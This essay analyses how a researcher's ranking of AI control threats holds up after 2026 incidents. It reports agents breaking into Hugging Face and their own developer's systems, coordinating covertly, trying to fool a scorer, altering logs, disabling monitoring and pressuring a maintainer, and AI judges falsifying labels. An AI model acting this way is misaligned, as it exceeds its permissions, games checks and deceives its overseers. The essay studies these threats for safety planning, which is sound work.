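In 2026, AI agents at several companies got onto the open internet during tests and broke into unrelated organisations. Greenblatt had ranked such attacks last among his seven priorities. In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, he called preventing them "plausibly very easy", provided that companies monitored their AIs "reasonably at all" and that the AIs were not hiding useful work inside innocent-looking output. He was referring only to AIs still being monitored, because he counted attacks by rogue deployments under his higher priorities.

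### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from this group.

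Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did next. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some became coordinators and assigned work to others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

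Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to find answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. The investigators had an AI sort 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their main motive. It classified about 60 as trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as looking for solutions, though the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have received full marks for the answers they already had.

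Agents often noted that the attack went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none of them did.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes another case from mid-June, in which OpenAI's agents swapped answers on an obscure German wiki. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier run of the same test, but the staff on duty advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic brought down the internal service, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The company closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July,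 four days after Hugging Face announced it.

### The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems

On 19 July, agents took control of the machine running their sandbox and moved on to connected systems inside OpenAI. The same day, agents built on a different unreleased model found keys and code the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the internal service. They then took full control of a computing cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

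Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, said in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra*, that the later agents had also finished a project the earlier ones had left incomplete. The joint investigation stopped at 13 July, so she was relying on OpenAI's account for this. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

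### Cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's four break-ins, the earliest in January 2026, all happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to reach a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

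Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task, although it has studied the Opus 4.6 case less closely than the others. It did find that the models acted recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 kept concluding that the internet was simulated. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

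In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, as Anthropic acknowledged in August. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Whether last place was a mistake

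These cases could mean that AIs are more likely to attack outsiders than Greenblatt assumed. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates are high, but the models in these tests were asked to hack something, usually with safeguards off. When OpenAI reran its test with the software and instructions that its customers use, the models' tendency to break into off-limits systems fell by up to a factor of 100. So there is strong evidence that attacks are likely in cybersecurity tests, but only weak evidence that they are likely in ordinary use.

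Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. It would have left seven of the 700 attackers if their number had fallen in proportion, and a single agent found the credentials that let the others into Hugging Face.

A better explanation is that prevention was fairly easy and companies neglected it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that a safeguard on its released models would have blocked the three it studied in depth. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that an automatic review system it recommends to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Both companies were testing their own safeguards on attacks they already knew about, which probably makes the safeguards look better than they are. Still, Greenblatt's judgement was conditional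 on reasonable monitoring, and OpenAI ran the test without that review system and was slow to act on the alerts its security tools raised. The break-in is stronger evidence that companies won't take easy precautions unprompted than that the precautions are hard.

"Very easy" does look too strong. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they escaped through previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Redwood Research later reported that OpenAI's agents keep disabling monitoring and that the company's handling of this is only partly adequate.

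An easily prevented threat can rank higher for a while if few people are working on it. Suppose the events of 2026 raise the chance of an attempted attack on outsiders from 50%, the figure in the earlier worked example, to 90%, and the chance that it succeeds from 50% to 80%. If each unit of effort still removes half of the remaining risk, the first unit is worth 0.36, twice as much as a unit of work on sabotaged safety research. The second is worth 0.18 and the third 0.09. If companies now do the first two units for their own reasons, a safety researcher would achieve more by working on either of the other threats in the example than by adding a third unit. The work was therefore most valuable before July 2026, when few people were doing it.

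The harm was also far from existential, and Greenblatt was ranking existential risks. Hugging Face had locked the agents out by 13 July, and most of them had already stopped running. In the worked example, a serious attack on an outside organisation has a severity of 1, against 100 for a rogue internal deployment. Even if agents always attempted such attacks and always succeeded, the expected loss would be 1.0, only equal to that of rogue deployment. Last place therefore still looks right on severity for break-ins like these. Greenblatt's category also included terrorism, and none of the 2026 cases came close to testing his judgement on that.

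### When an outside attack is also an inside one

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, argued that the greater danger was inside OpenAI. She thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which would begin with the AI company itself. If the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness increased by as much again, they might try hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside the company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring while the company handed the agents more and more of its work. She expected agents to be able to set up such a deployment within six months, or by about February 2027.

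Parts of this had already happened at OpenAI. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with a larger budget, and a different model continued the work ten days later. Google DeepMind's researchers had doubted that short-lived copies could sustain a long campaign. When OpenAI cleaned up its systems, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

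Misconduct by some agents had also, in effect, helped to teach a later model to misbehave, though no agent seems to have planned this. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while an earlier message board was in use. When OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply because training had rewarded it.

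Whether any of this was a rogue deployment depends on the definition. OpenAI had approved the test and knew the agents were running, but did not know what they were doing. This most closely matches the threat on Google DeepMind's list in which agents run with their safety measures switched on but ineffective.

The agents' motive is the main reason to resist Cotra's comparison. They were trying to score well on a test, and METR and Greenblatt found that they often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The Hugging Face agents belong in the first category. Cotra accepts that they were not trying very hard to be stealthy, but thinks they could easily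 have managed it if they had cared about fooling people instead of the scorer. This is plausible for a few days, but staying hidden for months from people who are looking is much harder, and OpenAI began shutting the agents out within a day or so of the alert on 19 July.

The threat Greenblatt ranks last covers only agents that are under some monitoring. Once agents escape monitoring and attack somebody, the attack falls under his first or third priority. This overlap is a reason to work on those priorities rather than to rank the last threat higher. It is also a reason to favour projects that address the last threat along with the higher priorities, such as finding and closing the channels through which agents can reach one another. Companies cannot do this by testing agents one at a time. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety in single agents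 often does not carry over to groups.

Attacks on outsiders are also more likely to become public, because an outside victim has its own security team and a strong reason to disclose the attack. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the incident, calls it highly fortunate that the agents attacked Hugging Face, because the public would otherwise not know about the failures inside OpenAI. Published incidents therefore probably exaggerate how common outside attacks are compared with internal ones.

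### Manipulation of staff and the public

Greenblatt ranked manipulation fourth. He thought gradual influence over people was the side effect most likely to get past reasonable checks. But he was not very worried about the forms that could survive basic checks and training, and he saw less need to solve the problem immediately.

The best argument for ranking manipulation higher is that every other safeguard relies on people to act. If an agent has convinced staff that a monitor's alarms are usually false, those alarms achieve nothing, and the agent can do this without breaking any security invariant. The advice on 27 June that OpenAI need not stop its test shows how much can depend on one judgement by the people on duty, although there is no sign that agents influenced that advice.

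Small effects on several people can add up. Suppose a company will release a dangerous model only if none of five reviewers objects, and each has an independent 50% chance of objecting. The model is released about 3% of the time. If months of working with a persuasive agent lower each reviewer's chance of objecting to 30%, it is released about 17% of the time. No single conversation has to look like manipulation, and each reviewer would still feel free to object.

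The strongest recent evidence concerns cruder behaviour than the quiet influence that Greenblatt thought could escape notice. Anthropic recounts that when a volunteer who maintains a public software library rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anderson describes a case in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing a maintainer to accept malicious code. These cases show that agents will put pressure on people to get a task done. They reveal little about quiet influence, because an agent that attacks someone in public is easy to catch.

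Astral Codex Ten asks whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way in. The Hugging Face investigation found some restraint. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the others for permission. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. These agents were already taking part in a large break-in, so a model's willingness to hack may not reliably predict its willingness to deceive people. But this was only one veto, and other agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions. "Recruiters" on the message board also pressed fellow agents to give up their own chance of passing for the good of the group.

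The case for a higher ranking is stronger for manipulation of a company's own staff than for manipulation of the public. A few employees decide whether to investigate an alert or release a model, and they may work with the same agents every day. An agent trying to change the outcome of a public debate would have to sway far more people, many of whom it couldn't reach, while journalists, rivals and regulators watched. There is still much less evidence for either kind of manipulation than for sabotaged research, which is a reason to study influence on staff before giving it a large share of the effort.

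### Sandbagging and whether tests can be trusted

Greenblatt's fifth priority combined AIs that sandbag on tests of their abilities with AIs that manipulate the experiments people run on them. His post gives no separate argument for ranking them there. A likely reason is that neither does any harm by itself; for example, a model can hide its skill at hacking without hacking anything.

Yet every estimate of what a model could achieve depends on such tests. In the worked example, an attempted rogue internal deployment had a 20% chance of success and an expected loss of 1.0. If the model hid its ability and the tests put the chance at 1%, the company would calculate an expected loss of 0.05 and move the threat from first place to last, below attacks on outsiders. Assuming that the model will certainly attack does not help, because the error is in the estimate of its ability. On this argument,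 researchers should make sure the tests are sound before they rank anything else.

The size of this effect depends on how likely sandbagging is. Suppose tests give an estimated loss of 0.05, but there is a 2% chance that the model is sandbagging and the true loss is 1.0. The expected loss is then about 0.07, and the ranking barely changes. If the chance of sandbagging were 50%, the expected loss would be about 0.53, and rogue deployment would again rank above attacks on outsiders.

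Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that sandbagging on ability tests is not yet common. A model trying to score well has little reason to underperform, and the agents in OpenAI's test went to great lengths to do well. The tests still misled the companies, for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI underestimated its model, though there was no sign that the model was holding back. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's, partly because nobody had built a test that had no permitted solution and gave some signs of being simulated and others of being real.

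Manipulation of experiments is a more pressing problem. Cheating on a safety test would make a dangerous model look safe, whereas cheating to get a high score on a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which at worst leads to needless caution. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* reports a study in which Claude models acting as judges knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the right label would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. That is the highest rate found, not a typical one, but the study shows that models sometimes falsify the judgements developers use to train other models.

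The records of a test may be unreliable too. At OpenAI, many agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions so that the scorer would not see how they had cheated. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR and Greenblatt found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had given them, though the two findings may concern different sets of logs. The false entries they found were small, obvious trial edits. The investigators could tell what the agents were attempting because the agents had not altered their written reasoning, so a model that falsified its reasoning as well as its logs would be much harder to catch.

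Greenblatt's fifth priority therefore deserves to rank higher, mainly because of its second half. Independent checks on test records and on AI judges would improve the estimates for every threat, whether or not any model is sandbagging. But these checks are hard to do without relying on AI. The Hugging Face investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

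## How the ranking changes with a developer's time and resources

Greenblatt wrote his ranking for a developer willing to pause for about six months to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. He expected a much less or much more patient developer to need a different order. The order changes largely because tractability (r in the earlier formula) varies between developers. A safeguard reduces risk only once a company adopts it, and companies differ widely in what they will give up for safety.

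Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he used to see misaligned AI as a really hard problem. He now thinks a company could deal with much of it by taking about 40 known measures, none of which seems that hard. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have time to adopt or be willing to adopt.

### Less time, or much more

Greenblatt's original post for Redwood Research covers the other two cases in a few sentences. These are his top three priorities in each case:

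| Developer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has little will to slow down | Getting useful, unsabotaged work | Rogue internal deployments | Self-exfiltration and other security failures |
| Would pause for about six months | Rogue internal deployments | Getting useful, unsabotaged work | Self-exfiltration and other security failures |
| Would probably pause for more than five years, unless AIs prevented it | Rogue internal deployments | Self-exfiltration | Getting useful, unsabotaged work |

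The last row is tentative because Greenblatt said only that he would "potentially" move self-exfiltration up. He would still prioritize AI work that helps prevent escapes.

Greenblatt put useful work first for an unwilling developer because it might be infeasible to stop rogue internal deployments there. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris described what such a company might look like. Ten employees worry about misalignment and the rest mostly don't. The ten might get 3% of the company's computing power, and the company would drop any safeguard that made other people's work harder. But within their own team, they could use methods as complicated as they liked. They could therefore check their own agents' safety research carefully but could not impose new restrictions on every agent that can reach the datacentre, which fits Greenblatt's order well.

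Commenters thought even this picture was too hopeful. One expected the team to get about 0.3% of the computing power and said that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. The commenter allowed a partial exception for reviewing internal agents' activity afterward. Such a review might catch a small rogue deployment before it grew, so "infeasible" is probably too strong a word for small rogue deployments.

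An unwilling developer also makes rogue deployments more dangerous, which counts against moving them down. In the earlier worked example, rogue internal deployment had an expected loss of 1.0 and sabotaged safety research had 0.9. The shares of risk removed below are invented too:

- At a willing developer, a unit of effort removes 25% of the first risk or 20% of the second. It is worth 0.25 against rogue deployments and 0.18 against sabotage, so rogue deployments come first.
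- At an unwilling one, it removes only 2% or 10%. It is then worth 0.02 against rogue deployments and 0.09 against sabotage.

If weak defences also tripled a rogue deployment's chance of success, its expected loss would rise to 3.0, and a unit of effort against it would remove 0.06 of that loss. That is still less than 0.09, but rogue deployments would return to first place if a unit of effort removed just over 3% of the risk instead of 2%. Greenblatt's change of order therefore holds only if almost nothing can be done to prevent rogue deployments. A company that has neglected its monitoring, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face break-in, may still have easy improvements to make.

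A company's reason for adopting safety measures also matters. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, also by Shlegeris, distinguishes two kinds of constrained developer. One shares the safety researchers' beliefs but has to hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is close behind. It will adopt whatever removes the most risk for a given amount of time and resources. The other acts because employees, regulators or outside assessors put pressure on it, so it will adopt whatever satisfies them. How likely it is to adopt a measure then depends on how easily outsiders can understand, demand and verify that measure.

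An inspector can check whether a company follows a rule such as "every internal AI agent is monitored" much more easily than whether its safety research is sound. That difference could put rogue deployments back at the top of the list, even at an unwilling company.

Escape is a greater threat during a long pause than a short one if it would cancel the benefit of the pause. In an invented example, a five-year pause cuts the risk of a later catastrophe from 50% to 10%, and a six-month pause cuts it only to 45%. If an AI has a 10% chance of escaping, and an escape cancels the whole benefit, the possibility of escape adds 4 percentage points to the expected risk with the long pause and half a point with the short one. During a long pause, people would also have years to do safety research themselves, so they would depend less on AIs for it.

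But a pause that long would probably need an international agreement, and that agreement might make escape less dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. An escaped AI would then have trouble finding chips to run on, or a government with chips to spare. The argument for ranking self-exfiltration higher is strongest when a pause lacks this kind of tracking.

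### Plans A to D

Greenblatt has since described a fuller range of cases, which he calls Plans A to D, ordered from most to least political will.

Under Plan A, governments agree on a long slowdown. *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal followed by a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and keep the process reversible.

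Plan B is for a world where no deal is possible. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States would continue development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down as well.

In Plan C, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and will spend much of that lead on safety. Greenblatt's six-month developer fits Plan C. In Plan D, the leading company keeps training more capable models and its safety staff can do nothing about it, much as in Shlegeris's story of the ten employees.

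*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's roadmap for Plan C. The roadmap's ranking of threats looks quite different from Greenblatt's earlier one, although both assume a similar developer. AIs planting backdoors in future models come first, and sabotaged safety research comes second. AIs gaining political influence comes third, because an AI that controlled a company's decisions could get people to turn off the safeguards. Escape and the theft of research secrets come fourth.

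Rogue internal deployments are unranked in this list. Greenblatt and Larsen treat preventing them as a step towards preventing all the other threats. For example, an unmonitored copy of the AI could run experiments on how to place a backdoor and then alter the next model directly. The two rankings therefore disagree less than they appear to, since one includes a means of attack and the other mostly lists the goals of attacks.

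The newer list may still be more useful in Plan D. An agent with ordinary permissions might plant a backdoor while preparing training data, without starting a rogue deployment. A team too weak to police the whole datacentre might be able to inspect the data for the next training run.

Neither ranking should carry great weight. Greenblatt and Larsen call their roadmap a very rough draft, and they think the most likely result of following it is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. They also expect companies to do something much less reasonable than follow it.

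### Which work to protect first

"Useful work" ranges from debugging to philosophy, and Greenblatt ranked it mainly by how easily people can check it. He put easily checked safety research first, which consists mostly of conventional machine-learning experiments.

The next category is a wider range of software work that people can check fairly well, including improving security, demonstrating what powerful models can do, putting safety methods into practice, generating training data and writing machine-learning papers. The category after that is important non-software tasks that people can check only in part, such as biodefence and possibly weapons research. For weapons, he thought preventing sabotage mattered more than getting useful results. A likely reason is that a weapon an AI can secretly control is dangerous in itself, while one that doesn't work wastes money.

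Conceptual research, finding new fields of research and giving strategic advice are much further down, in sixth place on his main list.

Ease of checking explains only part of the order. Greenblatt put security work slightly below safety research because he thought a shortage of labour was less of an obstacle in security work. He recognised that sabotaged biodefence or weapons could directly help an AI to take over, but he ranked them lower because he was more worried about sabotage that would spoil his plan for getting out of the dangerous period.

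### Handing over to a trustworthy successor

Under that plan, a company uses AIs it doesn't trust, under close control, to help build a successor it can trust. The successor only needs to be capable enough to replace people in AI safety work. People then hand that work over to it.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), also by Greenblatt, the successor would have to build later and more capable models, keep them aligned, deal with threats from other AI projects, and make most of the strategic decisions. People would keep control of long-term questions of value, such as how the world should be governed. The first successor would only have to be aligned and wise enough that each model it built was better at the job than the last. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this self-improving process is possible, but he is unsure how hard it would be to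 start.

Greenblatt wants the handover to happen when models are only a little above the minimum ability needed, because weaker models are less likely to scheme and are easier for people to oversee and contain. They would still be fast. He suggests AIs no more capable than the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people.

The timing of the pause follows from the same plan. In one estimate reported in the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt assumed that AI would speed up safety research less than AI research in general:

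safety research speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

When AI makes AI research three times as fast, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast. When AI research is 15 times as fast, safety research goes about 5.1 times as fast. A six-month pause would therefore produce about a year's worth of safety research at the earlier point and about two and a half years' worth at the later one. This is why the roadmap would have a company delay its pause until its models are almost capable enough for the handover. The company would have to contain more dangerous models in the meantime, accepting some of that risk to get more safety research out of the pause.

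The company could not use its whole lead for the pause, because the successor would need some of it too. Greenblatt estimated that if the handover began well, the AIs would have roughly a 90% chance or better of managing the remaining risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. A six-month lead would then leave about five months for the pause.

The plan explains why Greenblatt put easily checked research so far ahead of conceptual research. He wrote in 2025 that good conceptual work from untrusted AIs "would help substantially", but that the minimal version of the plan did not need it. This is harder to accept after his 2026 post, in which the successor must be good at messy, confusing work that people can't check. The two positions are consistent if the untrusted AIs do only checkable work and the successor does the rest. But somebody has to establish that the successor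 is good at conceptual work before trusting it with that work, and the plan postpones this problem until just before the handover, when mistakes would do the most damage.

The roadmap proposes testing AIs on hard questions that people have already answered. Researchers might train a model on limited data and see whether it rediscovers known results in physics or economics, or ask it to reproduce unpublished work on AI safety. These tests would help only if skill at answered questions carried over to unanswered ones. That uncertainty is a reason to begin working on conceptual research well before the pause, even if it ranks below easily checked research for now.

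### If the plan fails

Wentworth, who doubts that people can tell good AI safety research from bad, would say that the successor cannot be made trustworthy without hard conceptual advances. In an invented example, the checkable research has a 60% chance of going well, and conceptual advances, if they are also necessary, have a 20% chance of being made. A unit of effort could raise the first chance by 10 percentage points or the second by 4. With these numbers, someone would have to be more than about 96% sure that conceptual advances are necessary before putting them first.

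If the advances are certain to be necessary, the plan has a 12% chance of success. Effort on checkable research raises this to 14% and effort on conceptual research raises it to 14.4%, so conceptual research comes first even though it is harder to improve. If there is only an even chance that the advances are necessary, checkable research adds an average of 6 percentage points and conceptual research adds 1.2. On these figures, conceptual research comes first only for someone who is at least about 96% sure that the advances are necessary. Greenblatt's order therefore holds even for someone with considerable doubt about his plan, though probably not for someone as pessimistic as Wentworth.

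A company might also decide that no handover would be safe. It could keep its AIs under control for longer and use them to gain time, for instance by developing technology to verify an international agreement or showing governments the dangers of AI. Work that people can only partly check would then become more important, and so would protecting it from sabotage. Rogue deployments and escapes would also remain threats for longer, and the models involved would be increasingly capable.

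Another alternative in the roadmap is to emulate human brains on computers, so that human minds could keep up with AI. The roadmap's guess, made with very low confidence, is that this might take three to five years with powerful AIs and an enormous budget. It describes the approach as almost hopeless under Plan C. A company or government that tried it would need a long pause, so self-exfiltration would become a higher priority for the reason Greenblatt gave. A leading company could also stop advancing, let its rivals overtake it, and give them its safety research. It would then have even more reason to focus on research that others could check and use.

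Perhaps the most likely failure is that nobody deliberately hands the work over to AIs. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to keep building more capable models until people can no longer follow what is happening, and that the AIs will then be in charge of the work whether or not anyone has tested them for it. A ranking that assumes a planned pause would be little help in that situation.

### What developers were doing in late 2026

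Anthropic provides the clearest evidence of a developer accepting some delay. In an essay on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a follow-up to one in September that had called for a slowdown. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted it.

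Six weeks is about a quarter of the pause that Greenblatt assumed. The delay's effect on AI progress was much smaller, because Anthropic's other research continued. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thought this slightly too low. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expected this practice, if continued, to have a larger effect, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

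The modelled delay is a poor measure of how well Anthropic could address the threats. Security staff get six more weeks to protect the weights, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later than they otherwise would. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. This move may matter more for control research than the delay, because those researchers can build and run safeguards that a team of ten could not.

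Anthropic still doesn't fit Greenblatt's six-month case well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he favours slowing it down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead that paused for six would end up three months behind, so even a developer willing to pause might need its rivals to slow down too.

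The evidence about OpenAI is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. A stronger sign of willingness is that it accepted costly monitoring of its most capable training runs, far more than ten employees with little influence could demand. But it did this in response to the Hugging Face break-in, after missing earlier warnings, so it looks more like the developer that responds to outside pressure than like either of Greenblatt's less hurried cases. Google DeepMind has published a detailed plan for controlling its own agents, but a plan for safeguards is weak evidence that a company would pause.

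There is little sign yet of the long pause. Amodei welcomes a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other, but that falls far short of an agreement on where every chip is. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China. For now, the situation seems to be somewhere between Greenblatt's scenario with an unwilling developer and his six-month scenario.

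A control researcher outside these companies may not know which kind of developer will be in the lead when the danger comes. If there is a 50% chance that the leader will be willing to pause, work on rogue internal deployments and work on sabotaged research are equally valuable under the invented figures above, leaving aside the extra danger at an unwilling developer. If the chance is higher, work on rogue deployments comes first. Some projects would help whichever kind of developer leads. Shlegeris recommended developing safeguards that require few resources, that one small team can run without disturbing anyone else, and that a more careful company can pass on to a careless rival. In his later post he still expected such safeguards to matter, but he had become keener on getting companies to make larger sacrifices for safety.
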